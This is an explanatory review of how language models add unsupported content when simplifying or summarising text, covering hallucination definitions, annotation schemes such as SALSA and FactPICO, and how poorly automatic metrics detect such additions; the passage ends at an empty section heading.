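# Content that language models add when they simplify or summarise text: how it is detected and why it matters

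## What counts as added content in a simplification or summary

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that a wider audience can understand it, while keeping its central meaning. The usual readers are children, language learners and people with language impairments. Text summarisation means producing a shorter version of a document that preserves its information. Language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now do both on request. The model receives a *source* and produces an *output*. Researchers often also have a *reference*, a simplification or summary written by a person, which they use to train or score a model.

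Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024) note in *Evaluating Document Simplification* that a simplification is usually only slightly shorter than its source and often has more sentences, because the writer has split the long ones. A summary, by contrast, can drop most of a document and leave the rest just as hard to read. A plain-language summary has to be both short and easy to read. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, attaches one to each review. Its *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) sets a limit of 850 words, rules out confidence intervals and suggests "blood thinners" in place of "anticoagulants".

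All three kinds of text are supposed to restate the source's content, but models sometimes add to it. *Added content* is anything in the output that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true or helpful.

### One sentence, five outputs

A model that tries to simplify the invented source sentence "Healthy kidneys filter urea from the blood and excrete it in the urine" might produce any of these versions.

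| Output | Does the source support all of it? | Is all of it true? | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood, and it leaves the body in the urine. | Yes | Yes | Faithful output |
| The same, plus: Urea is waste that the body makes when it breaks down protein. | No | Yes | Elaboration |
| The same, plus: Farmers use urea as fertiliser. | No | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, true |
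| The same, plus: Urea gives urine its yellow colour. | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination, false |
| Healthy kidneys leave urea in the blood, and none of it reaches the urine. | No | No | Intrinsic hallucination |

The two questions at the top of the table correspond to *faithfulness*, the output's agreement with the source, and *factuality*, its agreement with the world. An output that has one usually has the other if the source is accurate, but may not if the source is wrong. For example, if the source said that the kidneys make urea (the liver makes most of it), a faithful output would repeat the mistake, and an output that named the liver would be correct but unfaithful.

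The two questions don't capture every difference that matters to a reader. The protein sentence and the fertiliser sentence have the same answers, although the first explains a word the reader may not know and the second is off topic. Telling them apart requires judging relevance, which depends on the reader. An *elaboration* is added content that is correct, relevant and helpful. Some annotators of summaries call harmless additions "benign hallucinations".

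The claim about yellow urine and the claim that urea stays in the blood also get identical answers, but a checker would catch them in different ways. Anyone with the source can see that it contradicts the urea claim. Refuting the colour claim requires knowing from elsewhere that a different substance colours urine. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that contradictions are often easier to detect because the evidence against them is already in the source.

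### What researchers call a hallucination

The standard definitions come from work on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of words in a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that is not there.

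Maynez and colleagues' main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan appears in the article as Goldsmith's likely rival, but nothing in it confirms that he had ever been mayor, so they class the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination. Another system dated the election to 2016. The year is an extrinsic hallucination because it is not in the article, but it is correct and also appears in the journalist's summary.

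*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses slightly different definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying they rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A statement about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but the phrase about Khan could change category under the survey's wording, because it recombines words from the article without clearly contradicting any of them. Later work has mostly adopted the survey's definition based on contradiction.

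The meaning of the broader word, "hallucination", has shifted further. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace it from output unfaithful to a source, through output false about the world, to output that conflicts with instructions or logic. The strictest recent usage also requires unwarranted confidence. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the word for confident wrong answers. The protein and fertiliser sentences are both hallucinations under the 2020 definition, but neither would be under their narrower definition if "wrong" means false about the world.

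Researchers disagree about whether a summary may contain true additions. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus, but they accept additions that improve the summary and are true given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They argue that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience.

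Others allow much less. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* treats any content not grounded in the source as undesired in faithful summarisation. Under the instruction for automatic judging in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The instruction adds, "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." The definition of urea, the fertiliser and the yellow colour would all fail that test, and the results would not distinguish between them. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the judges followed.

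### Why simplification makes the boundary hard

A summariser can usually follow the strict rule with little loss to the reader. The rule is harder for a simplifier to follow. "Urea", for example, has no everyday synonym, so a reader who does not know the word needs an explanation that the source does not contain.

Professional editors routinely add such explanations. In *Elaborative Simplification*, Srikanth and Li (2020) studied Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors had rewritten for lower school grades. In an article about scans of Egyptian mummies, the editor added two sentences that had no counterpart in the original. The first explained that an artery is a tube that carries blood through the body, and the second that an artery could show whether the person had been healthy. Srikanth and Li used software to find sentences in the simplified articles with no match in the source,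 had people check 4,178 of them, and identified 1,299 elaborations.

A dictionary could have supplied relatively few of these elaborations. Srikanth and Li rated each one by how closely it depended on the article around it. Only 406 fell into the lowest category, which includes plain definitions, while 470 fell into the highest, which includes inferences and clarifications of the article's own points. In a story about a girl who attends two schools each year, an editor added that switching schools makes it harder to learn. This causal claim is reasonable and probably helpful, but a strict checker would have to mark it as unsupported. Another editor added that millions of tourists visit the National Mall in Washington every year, which the annotators also accepted as an elaboration. It is hard to say how this differs from the fertiliser example.

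People do not agree very well on these cases, even before considering whether the added content is true or useful. Srikanth and Li's two expert annotators scored 0.75 for agreement on whether a sentence contained new content, while thirteen student volunteers scored 0.37, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Additions are even more frequent in medicine. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators with biomedical training compared 200 plain-language summaries, all written by people and mostly from Cochrane, with the abstracts of the same papers. They classed 44% of the 2,740 sentences as elaborative explanations, and for 66% of those, the abstract contained nothing to verify them against. The sample favours explanation somewhat, because You and Guo picked the most readable summaries available. Agreement on the label was also only 0.43.

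The 44% is not a rate of invention. You and Guo assume that every sentence is true, because the same people wrote the abstract and the summary. Of the 1,213 explanatory sentences, 512 report methods or results and contain no definition or background. Those probably came from the full review. Cochrane's current guidance directs writers to the review's background section, tables of findings and discussion, as well as the abstract. It also instructs them to define any technical terms they use, which is in tension with another instruction, "do not add any new information to the summary". A writer can follow both if the review itself contains the definitions. A model that imitates these summaries from the abstract alone has no full review to draw on.

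So whether content counts as added depends on how much text is treated as the source. Cripwell and colleagues raise the same problem on a smaller scale. When annotators compare one sentence with its simplified version, content that looks new may have moved there from a neighbouring sentence.

Some datasets make adding content part of the task. For *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts* (Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman, 2023), experts rewrote 750 abstracts sentence by sentence. They could change a sentence's meaning only by removing something the public did not need or by adding an explanation to aid understanding.

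### What the output keeps and what it loses

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) labels sentence pairs for inserted, deleted and substituted information. A later scheme divides the changes into 21 types of edit. The 2022 paper also borrows two terms from the evaluation of search engines and classifiers. *Precision* is the share of the output's content that also appears in the source, so added content lowers it. *Recall* is the share of the source's content that survives in the output, so omissions lower it.

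The kidney sentence contains three pieces of information: the kidneys take urea out of the blood, the urea leaves in the urine, and this is true of healthy kidneys. An output with all three pieces and the definition of urea has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. Both scores would be the same if the output had the false claim about colour instead of the definition. Precision measures how much a model has added, but not whether the addition is any good.

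Recall also doesn't distinguish harmless deletions from deletions that change a claim. Suppose the source is "Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood, and it leaves the body in the urine." The output "Healthy kidneys take urea out of the blood" omits the urine and is still true. The output "Kidneys take urea out of the blood, and it leaves the body in the urine" omits only the word "healthy", but is false for anyone whose kidneys have failed. Both outputs have a recall of 2/3, and both have perfect precision because every piece in them comes from the source. Yet deleting "healthy" adds content, because the second output makes a claim about all kidneys that the source neither states nor implies.

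Devaraj and colleagues found a sentence pair from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition in which leaving words out changes what is permitted. The original lets people add short cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it extends the permission to the unmodified version, where the original implicitly forbids it. Summaries of research can also widen a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats a finding in the past tense as a claim about one sample and a finding in the present tense as a claim about people in general. By that standard, a summariser who changes "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" has widened the conclusion.

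A model can get high precision and high recall by copying the source, so high scores on both do not guarantee a good simplification. Cripwell and colleagues tested four document-simplification models and found that none ranked first on both preservation of meaning and simplicity. The models that simplified more tended to lose more of the meaning.

### What the common scores compare

Researchers rarely have people read every output, so they rely on automatic scores. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), a set of measures for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. SARI, a score for simplification, also uses the source, and credits the output for adding, deleting and keeping the same words as the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) measures similarity of meaning instead of exact matches, by pairing each word or part of a word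 with its closest counterpart in the reference. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Classifiers that recognise entailment can test an output directly against its source.

ROUGE and BERTScore ignore the source and measure how closely a text resembles one person's version. When Attal and colleagues compared experts' versions of the same abstracts, single-word overlap was only 0.40 to 0.58 out of a possible 1, and they point out that two versions can differ this much and both be accurate. A model that defines urea correctly scores higher if the reference happens to define it in similar words. If the reference has no definition, the correct addition doesn't raise the score, and neither does the false claim about colour. Entailment doesn't depend on a reference, but even a perfect entailment classifier would reject both the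 definition and the false claim, because the source supports neither.

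## Sentence pairs labelled for inserted, deleted and substituted information

Before 2022, researchers looked for factual errors mainly in summaries. Devaraj and colleagues made the first systematic study of such errors in simplifications, using models that are now several generations old. They asked people to compare source sentences with their simplified versions and to judge insertions, deletions and substitutions separately. In their examples, "I went on a trip to Alaska last week" inserts the destination if the source mentions only a trip, "I bought it" deletes most of "Yesterday I bought a bagel", and changing a shelter's 100 cats to 200 is a substitution.

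### How the labels work

Each pair receives one label in each category. A 0 means no change or a trivial one, a 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, a 2 means that the main idea is lost, and a -1 marks gibberish.

The scale measures how much the output differs from the source, whether or not the changes help. Devaraj and colleagues call every change the labels capture an "error", including changes that would be acceptable in some simplification systems. Their insertion rates therefore cover all added content, both elaborations and hallucinations.

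Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the pairs after passing a test on ten pairs. Three workers labelled each pair, and the researchers kept the majority label. If all three chose different labels, the researchers dropped the pair from that category, which happened to about 4% of pairs for insertions. At least two of any three different labels are not 0, so most of the workers had seen a problem in every dropped pair. If anything, dropping these pairs makes the published rates slightly too low.

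Agreement between the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.639 for deletions, 0.425 for insertions and 0.200 for substitutions. The low figure for substitutions is probably due in part to their rarity, because when nearly every label is 0, a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha. The workers had some trouble judging the severity of insertions. When most of them saw an insertion, a majority chose the same label in 77% of cases, compared with 92% for deletions. The combined share of levels 1 and 2 is therefore more reliable than the split between them.

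The categories can overlap. One medical source sentence reported "no difference" in operating time or in complications around the time of surgery, but a model wrote that there was "not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference". Devaraj and colleagues present this as an insertion at the start of their paper and as a substitution in an appendix. Either label is defensible, because the model replaced the reported result and added a claim about the evidence that the source does not contain. A reader deciding between two operations would take different messages from the two sentences.

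### Insertions in sentences that people wrote

Devaraj and colleagues began with the human-written references in two collections for training and testing simplification models, Wikilarge and Newsela. Wikilarge contains about 296,000 sentence pairs that software matched between English Wikipedia and its Simple English edition. From Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten by editors, they used the versions for the lowest reading level.

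In the test sets, 31.3% of 400 Newsela pairs had a level 1 or level 2 insertion, compared with 6.6% of 359 Wikilarge pairs. Deletions were much more common in both, at 83.7% and 21.5%. Wikilarge had too few insertions to show a pattern, but there were several patterns in Newsela. Editors added "experts said" to statements that were not attributed to any expert in the source sentence. They also added phrases about time. A sentence about parents who could not afford their son's university classes became one that began "When he grew up", which the workers rated as level 1. Other editors made vague phrases specific. In one pair, a street in Baghdad described as "a hotbed of dissent" became a place where people hold protest marches. This was a level 2 insertion, because dissent does not have to involve a march.

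None of these additions is long, and the length of a simplified sentence is generally a poor guide to whether it contains one. Newsela sentences with a level 1 insertion were still 19% shorter than their sources on average, because the editors cut more than they added.

### Facts that may come from another sentence

The Newsela editors rewrote whole articles, so a fact that looks new in one pair may have come from a neighbouring sentence. The protest marches, for example, may well appear elsewhere in the original article. Devaraj and colleagues raise this problem, and it is the main reason to doubt that 31.3% of the pairs contain anything new.

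In earlier work on the same collection, Srikanth and Li used software that found no match for 6,207 of 54,892 simplified sentences. People then checked about two thirds of the unmatched sentences, usually with five to seven sentences of each version to read, which was more of the article than the software used. They confirmed fewer than a third of the sentences they checked as new.

Reducing the 31.3% by the same proportion, to about 10%, would be unreliable because the two studies counted different things. Srikanth and Li counted whole sentences without a match, while Devaraj and colleagues mostly counted phrases inside matched sentences and did not report labels made with the full article in view. It is safest to treat 31.3% as close to an upper limit for these pairs and the true figure as unknown. Working with pairs also misses some additions, because a completely new sentence, such as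 the definition of an artery in the article about mummies, usually has no source sentence to pair with, so the workers never see it.

The objection applies much less to models. The models in this study received one sentence at a time, so a fact missing from that sentence could not have come from the rest of the article. The 31.3% also remains meaningful as a description of training data, whatever it implies about the editors, because in that share of pairs a model could reproduce the reference only by adding something it had not been shown.

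### What the models inserted

Devaraj and colleagues then had workers label the outputs of five models. Dress and EditNTS are recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. Access, ControlTS and T5 are transformers, the design behind today's language models. T5 had learned from large amounts of general text before the researchers trained it to simplify. They used a version with about 220 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by present standards.

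The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs with each label. The deletion and substitution columns combine levels 1 and 2.

| Simplified text | Collection | Insertion, level 1 | Insertion, level 2 | Deletion | Substitution | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | Wikilarge | 6.3 | 0.3 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Human references | Newsela | 20.2 | 11.1 | 83.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
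| T5 | Wikilarge | 1.6 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| T5 | Newsela | 9.6 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Access | Wikilarge | 8.2 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| ControlTS | Wikilarge | 7.8 | 1.7 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| EditNTS | Wikilarge | 4.9 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| EditNTS | Newsela | 0.7 | 2.7 | 63.2 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| Dress | Wikilarge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50.8 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Dress | Newsela | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 22.4 | 9.5 |

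(The gibberish column gives the share under the insertion category. It differs by a fraction of a point in the other two.)

T5 inserted information in 16.6% of its Newsela outputs and 2.4% of its Wikilarge outputs. The gap may come from T5 imitating its training data, but two other differences could have contributed. On Newsela, the researchers had T5 choose each word partly at random from the likelier candidates, which gives a model more chances to depart from its source. On Wikilarge, they had it search for the most probable sentence. T5 also changed very little on Wikilarge, which left it few opportunities to add anything. Its outputs without insertions had an average edit distance from the source of 0.08 on Wikilarge and 0.30 on Newsela, on a scale where 0 means an identical text.

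The samples were also small. The published percentages fit about 115 labelled outputs for Newsela and 125 for Wikilarge, which would mean eight sentences with level 2 insertions in Newsela and one in Wikilarge. The difference between the two collections is probably real, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

On Newsela, the two recurrent networks inserted little, but EditNTS produced gibberish in more than a quarter of its outputs. Substitutions were far more common in the outputs of Access and ControlTS than in the human references, so Devaraj and colleagues concluded that models introduce substitutions of their own as well as learning them from the data.

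They also applied the scheme to medical text in a very small pilot, using a model trained on paragraphs of Cochrane reviews and their plain-language summaries. One trained annotator labelled ten of the model's output paragraphs and found insertions in five, deletions in all ten and substitutions in two. One insertion turned "methodological limitations" into a statement that all the studies "were of poor quality". Ten paragraphs and one annotator are not enough to establish a rate, but they show that the problem is not confined to news and encyclopedia articles.

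### What the automatic scores missed

In 2022, the usual scores would have given a developer little warning of these insertions. Devaraj and colleagues compared the labels with the scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities consistently rise together, -1 when one consistently falls as the other rises, and 0 when they are unrelated. A useful quality score should fall as insertions get worse, so its correlation with the insertion labels should be strongly negative.

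The correlation between SARI, the standard simplification score, and insertions ranged from -0.144 to 0.105, depending on the model and collection. For T5 it was -0.050 on Wikilarge and -0.020 on Newsela. Because SARI only matches words, it cannot distinguish an invented phrase from a harmless paraphrase.

Similarity measures did better when the researchers compared the output directly with its source. BERTScore had a correlation of -0.40 with insertions and -0.75 with deletions, but this hardly improved on a simple count of shared words, which reached -0.39 and -0.70. Deletions are easier for both measures to detect because missing material clearly reduces the overlap, while an insertion may be only three words in a sentence that otherwise matches well.

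FactCC and DAE, two detectors designed to find factual errors in summaries, did no better on insertions. Their scores should rise with the severity of an error, but the correlation between score and severity was only 0.31 for FactCC and about 0.11 for DAE. DAE did better than FactCC on substitutions, with a correlation of about 0.27.

Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification with Error-based Human Assessment*, found that existing metrics could separate good simplifications from clearly bad ones but were not sensitive enough to rank GPT-4's generally good outputs. Most metrics also still score one sentence at a time, as Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025) note in *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*. The new document-level metrics in *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language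 Models* (2026) measure how well sentences connect, but they do not fully capture whether an addition is appropriate.

### A classifier trained on reversed deletions

Because the existing scores were poor, Devaraj and colleagues tried to train a program to assign the labels. They started from RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, and collected labels for 1,004 more sentence pairs. Only 104 of these pairs had a level 1 insertion and 40 had a level 2 insertion, which are very few examples to learn from.

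To get more examples, they made insertions by reversing deletions. For example, removing "to Alaska" from "I went on a trip to Alaska last week" creates a pair with a deletion. Using the short sentence as the source and the long one as the output turns the deletion into an insertion, without anyone having to invent a fact. They also replaced people's names with pronouns and swapped the two sentences, so that the name became the insertion. They labelled every inserted name as level 1. For phrases, they labelled moderately similar pairs (BERTScore 0.6 to 0.8) as level 1 and dissimilar pairs (0.2 to 0.4) as level 2, and discarded the rest.

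The researchers trained the classifier on these artificial pairs before training it on the human labels. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. For insertions, it scored 87.9 on level 0, but 36.6 on level 1 and 30.4 on level 2. The deletion classifier had far more real examples to learn from and scored 57.1 on level 1 and 52.1 on level 2. Scores for substitutions were the lowest, at 19.8 and 9.5. Without the artificial pairs, the insertion and substitution classifiers scored close to zero on at least one of the two error levels.

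The insertions this method produces may look quite different from the ones that matter most, which models make up. Each is a phrase that a person wrote and a program removed, so it fits its sentence perfectly and is usually true. The method also sets severity by BERTScore, which the same study had found to be only moderately related to insertions.

### Later studies of larger models

Researchers still judge added information, but have since changed the labels to suit better models. Wu and Arase (2024) used seven error types, including hallucination. Their scheme has no equivalent of the old gibberish label because they thought ungrammatical output was unlikely from advanced models. On sentences from Wikipedia and Newsela, GPT-4 produced fewer erroneous simplifications than a version of T5 trained for the task. In *BLESS* (2023), a comparison of many language models on single sentences, insertions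 were typically less frequent than other edits.

Medical text gives models more to explain, and the results there are less reassuring. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (Joseph, Kazanas and colleagues, 2023) cited Devaraj's work but rated factual problems on a single scale from 0 (none) to 2 (severe). On 100 English sentences from Cochrane abstracts, GPT-3 averaged 0.33 and the human references 0.25. The references scored above 0 partly because their writers had inserted and deleted information, as in Newsela. A single rating cannot show how much of either average comes from additions. A model can also score well by simplifying very little. GPT-3 scored an almost perfect 0.02 when simplifying into Spanish, apparently because some of its outputs were close to word-for-word translations.

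*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated additions from other errors and judged whether each addition was correct. GPT-4, Llama-2 and the smaller model Alpaca wrote plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomised trials, and two fifth-year medical students marked the added passages. The students agreed moderately well on which sentences contained additions (0.65) and better on whether an addition was correct (0.86, for 48 passages both had marked).

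| Model | Incorrect additions | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% |

The paper's text describes GPT-4's 31.3% as a share of all its additions, while its table defines the figure as a share of summaries. The arithmetic supports the table, since 36 of 115 summaries is exactly 31.3% and no whole number of additions would make 53 of them 31.3%. (The match with the Newsela figure is a coincidence.)

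Many of the correct additions were ones a good editor would make. For example, GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens "if your head jerks hard". The incorrect ones were often overconfident readings of the abstract. One trial set out to test whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats, and Llama-2 wrote that the drug "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". In another summary, GPT-4 wrote that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa" with arthritis pain. The annotator accepted that this was technically true but marked it as not factual because it was bad advice. Alpaca avoided most of these problems by copying from the abstracts. By a standard readability formula, its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts, while GPT-4's were almost three school grades easier.

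Models also still delete information. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) cites reports that they often lose information when just asked to simplify a whole document. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) examined what GPT-4 lost from 104 medical abstracts. Linguistics students wrote 1,000 questions about the missing information, of which 74% concerned content that had become too vague and 26% concerned content that had disappeared. Vague wording can also add a claim. One study found that exercise with electrical muscle stimulation improved the function of an artery in the arm, but GPT-4 wrote that it could improve "arm function", which the source doesn't support. The annotators recorded this as a loss.

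By 2026 some researchers had stopped treating additions as errors by default. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, studied letters that explain a cancer board's recommendations to patients. They argue that such letters need explanations from outside the source, and that penalising these explanations would make a model look worse than it is. They check instead whether outside information contradicts medical knowledge, distracts from the message or is missing when the patient needs it. Under these rules the fertiliser sentence would count as noise and the false claim about urine as a factual error, while leaving urea unexplained could count as an omission. *PERCS* (2025) takes a similar approach to summaries of medical abstracts, with separate labels for incorrect definitions, synonyms and background.

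Seven oncologists applied Pakull's scheme to 50 German letters by Llama-3.3-70B and found errors in 16% of 1,420 paragraphs. The model wrote half of the letters from instructions alone and half with an expert's example for each section. Adding examples improved most automatic scores across the eight models tested. However, 10 of the 25 letters written with examples contained at least one error that could harm a patient, compared with 5 of the 25 written without them. The difference was not statistically significant in this small sample, but the result does not support using the scores to check safety. The team tested only models that a hospital could run on a single processor, so the error rates do not describe the strongest models of 2026.

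Telling a model not to add information may not be enough to prevent it. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) covers a related task, in which four language models rewrote citizens' contributions to public consultations to make them clearer. Although the prompt ruled out new information, 72% of all errors were analysis or conclusions absent from the original. Some rewrites included justifications that the citizen had not given. The 72% is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often contributions were affected.

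Other comparisons favour the models. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* describes a 2023 contest on rewriting medical abstracts. Judges who did not know which texts humans had written rated the best system's versions above the experts' for both faithfulness and completeness. In *Redefining Simplicity* (2025), judges whose criteria included faithfulness also frequently preferred GPT-4o's simplifications to the human references. A model could get these results and still add content, because the human versions add content too.

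## Edit-by-edit annotation of simplifications

Devaraj and colleagues gave each sentence pair a single label for insertions, so a definition and a falsehood could get the same label. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces SALSA ("Success and FAilure-driven Linguistic Simplification Annotation"), a scheme that labels every edit separately and records successes as well as failures. Earlier schemes for marking passages in machine translations and other generated text recorded only errors. Heineman and colleagues object that this favours generic output over more varied output with minor mistakes.

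### How SALSA labels an edit

An annotator compares a source sentence with its simplified version in four steps.

1. The annotator marks the words that each edit affects. An edit can be an insertion, a deletion, a substitution, a reordering, a sentence split or a change of structure, such as from passive to active voice.
2. The annotator decides whether the edit gives less, the same, more or different information. A substitution with the same information is a paraphrase. A substitution with more information adds content, even though it looks like a change of wording.
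3. The annotator assigns one of 21 types. Seven are successes, 13 are failures and one covers trivial changes, such as an extra "the".
4. The annotator rates how much a success helps or a failure harms, from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). Deleting the date on which researchers revealed two security flaws is a 2, because the main point survives. Deleting "glycolysis" from a sentence that later calls it "it" is a 3, because the pronoun no longer refers to anything.

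Heineman and colleagues illustrate the edit types with one source sentence, "Many volatile organic chemicals are increasing in abundance in the lower troposphere." Five of these types cover added phrases.

| Words added | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| which harm our environment | Elaboration | Correct, relevant background |
| which are chemicals | Repetition | Nothing new |
| which are decreasing in our troposphere | Contradiction | The source has them increasing |
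| when they decide to | Factual error | False, but the source alone does not rule it out |
| unlike low vapor pressure chemicals | Irrelevant | Unrelated to the main idea |

A strict check for faithfulness would reject every phrase except the repetition. Under SALSA, the elaboration is acceptable and each of the other phrases is labelled as a different kind of error. The label "irrelevant" is the most debatable. Volatile chemicals evaporate easily, which is what a high vapour pressure means, so the contrast might help a chemistry student even if it confused most other readers. Heineman and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for relevance is ambiguous.

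SALSA leaves "hallucination" out of its labels because researchers define it in conflicting ways, and its error types are meant to cover anything the word might mean. The paper suggests reading "contradiction" as intrinsic hallucination and "factual error" as extrinsic hallucination, but the match is only approximate. The phrase about harming the environment is also extrinsic, although SALSA counts it as a success.

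SALSA also puts some contradictions under a different label. If a model replaces "increasing" with "decreasing", SALSA calls the edit an "information rewrite" and groups it with wording errors. The dataset has 159 labels for information rewrites and four for contradictions, so counting only the contradictions would probably miss most of the intrinsic hallucinations.

### What the annotators found

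Heineman and colleagues chose difficult sentences from Wikipedia articles of late 2022 and March 2023. The 100 in the main set averaged 37 words. Two people simplified each one, as did two sizes of T5, a paraphrasing model called MUSS, and GPT-3.5 both with worked examples in its prompt ("few-shot") and without them. Seven systems, including GPT-4 and the small open models Alpaca and Vicuna, simplified another 20 sentences, bringing the total to 840 simplifications.

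Six trained undergraduates did most of the labelling. Three of them selected the edits in each pair, a fourth annotator merged their selections, and the original three classified and rated the merged edits. This produced about 19,000 annotations.

Of the edits that models made, 16% were errors. The rate was 9% for few-shot GPT-3.5, the best model in the main comparison, and 6% for people. Most of the errors did not involve added content. The annotators recorded 771 bad deletions and 597 cases of needlessly complex wording, compared with 107 repetitions, 75 factual errors, 64 irrelevant additions and four contradictions.

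They also recorded 1,947 elaborations, so they judged almost nine in ten of the additions to be helpful. A strict checker could have reported as many as 2,090 unsupported additions in the same texts, of which SALSA's annotators considered only 143 false, contradictory or irrelevant. (The true gap is somewhat smaller, because some elaborations only spell out what the source means. Vicuna, for example, explained an "exponentially decaying curve" as one that gets smaller over time. The counts are also of labels, and several people labelled the same edit.)

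The ratings suggest that most elaborations helped only a little. They averaged 0.25, the lowest of any type of success, compared with 0.70 for paraphrases. Factual errors averaged -1.15 and contradictions -1.75, the two worst scores of any type. Some of these averages are closer to zero than the published scale of 1 to 3 should allow, so their order is more informative than their size.

Every model except T5 elaborated more than people did, and GPT-3.5 inserted content 17% more often. One source sentence mentioned "his second term" without naming the politician. GPT-3.5 added the name, Klaus Iohannis, which was correct and useful but did not come from the sentence.

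People more often generalised by removing detail, and bad deletions made up 35% of their errors, compared with 8% for few-shot GPT-3.5. Some deletions were matters of taste. In one, a person shortened "Unlike the first film adaptation, in which director Samuel Fuller removed" by cutting "in which director". The annotators disagreed about whether readers needed to know Fuller's job. More seriously, the shorter sentence seems to imply that Fuller did not make the first adaptation.

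Alpaca and Vicuna made about as many good and bad edits as GPT-3.5, but many more of their additions were false. One source sentence described an Indian "angel tax" meant to capture some of the income from foreign investors in start-ups. In the simplified version, the tax was meant to stop them from investing. Heineman and colleagues suggest that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones learn the larger models' style but not their knowledge. However, Alpaca and Vicuna each simplified only 20 sentences.

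### What a single score hides

The same edit can make a sentence easier to read and less accurate. A source sentence reported that grocery inflation in the United Kingdom had reached a record 17.1%, and GPT-4 wrote that the cost of groceries "has increased to a record 17.1%". "Cost" is easier to understand than "inflation", but the new sentence turns a rate of increase into a price. A rating for the whole sentence would combine the two effects, so nobody could tell from it what had gone wrong.

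Heineman and colleagues also combine their labels into a score for each sentence. They multiply each edit's rating by a weight for its type and a factor for its length, then add up the results. The length factor is 1.1 for an edit that affects a tenth of the text and 2.7 for one that affects all of it. Few-shot GPT-3.5 averaged 2.11 on this score and people averaged 2.04, even though GPT-3.5's edits were one and a half times as likely to be errors. GPT-3.5 made more edits, and its many small successes outweighed its mistakes in the score, but a well-chosen synonym does little to help a reader misled by a false phrase elsewhere in the sentence.

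### From errors per edit to errors per output

An error rate of 9% per edit leads to a higher error rate per output, because each output contains several edits. If every edit has a 9% chance of being an error and the errors are independent, an output with ten edits has a 61% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The chance is 38% with five edits and 85% with twenty. Even at the human rate of 6% per edit, 46% of outputs with ten edits would contain an error.

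The observed rate was similar, with 63% of outputs from GPT-3.5 and MUSS containing at least one error and a median of one error per output. The close match is partly luck, because the 63% includes outputs from MUSS, which made more errors than GPT-3.5, and because the number of edits varied. But it still supports Heineman and colleagues' view that the errors were spread across many outputs. If most of the errors had been in a few very bad outputs, far fewer than 61% of outputs would have had any.

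Faulty additions were less common than errors in general. The annotators found irrelevant or otherwise hallucinated insertions in 8% of sentences, information rewrites in 10% and contradictions in 1%. A rate per sentence understates how many documents are affected. If 8% of sentences contain a faulty insertion and the errors are independent, 57% of ten-sentence documents contain at least one. The 8% comes from old models and hard sentences, so it's not an estimate for current systems.

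### Where the annotators disagreed

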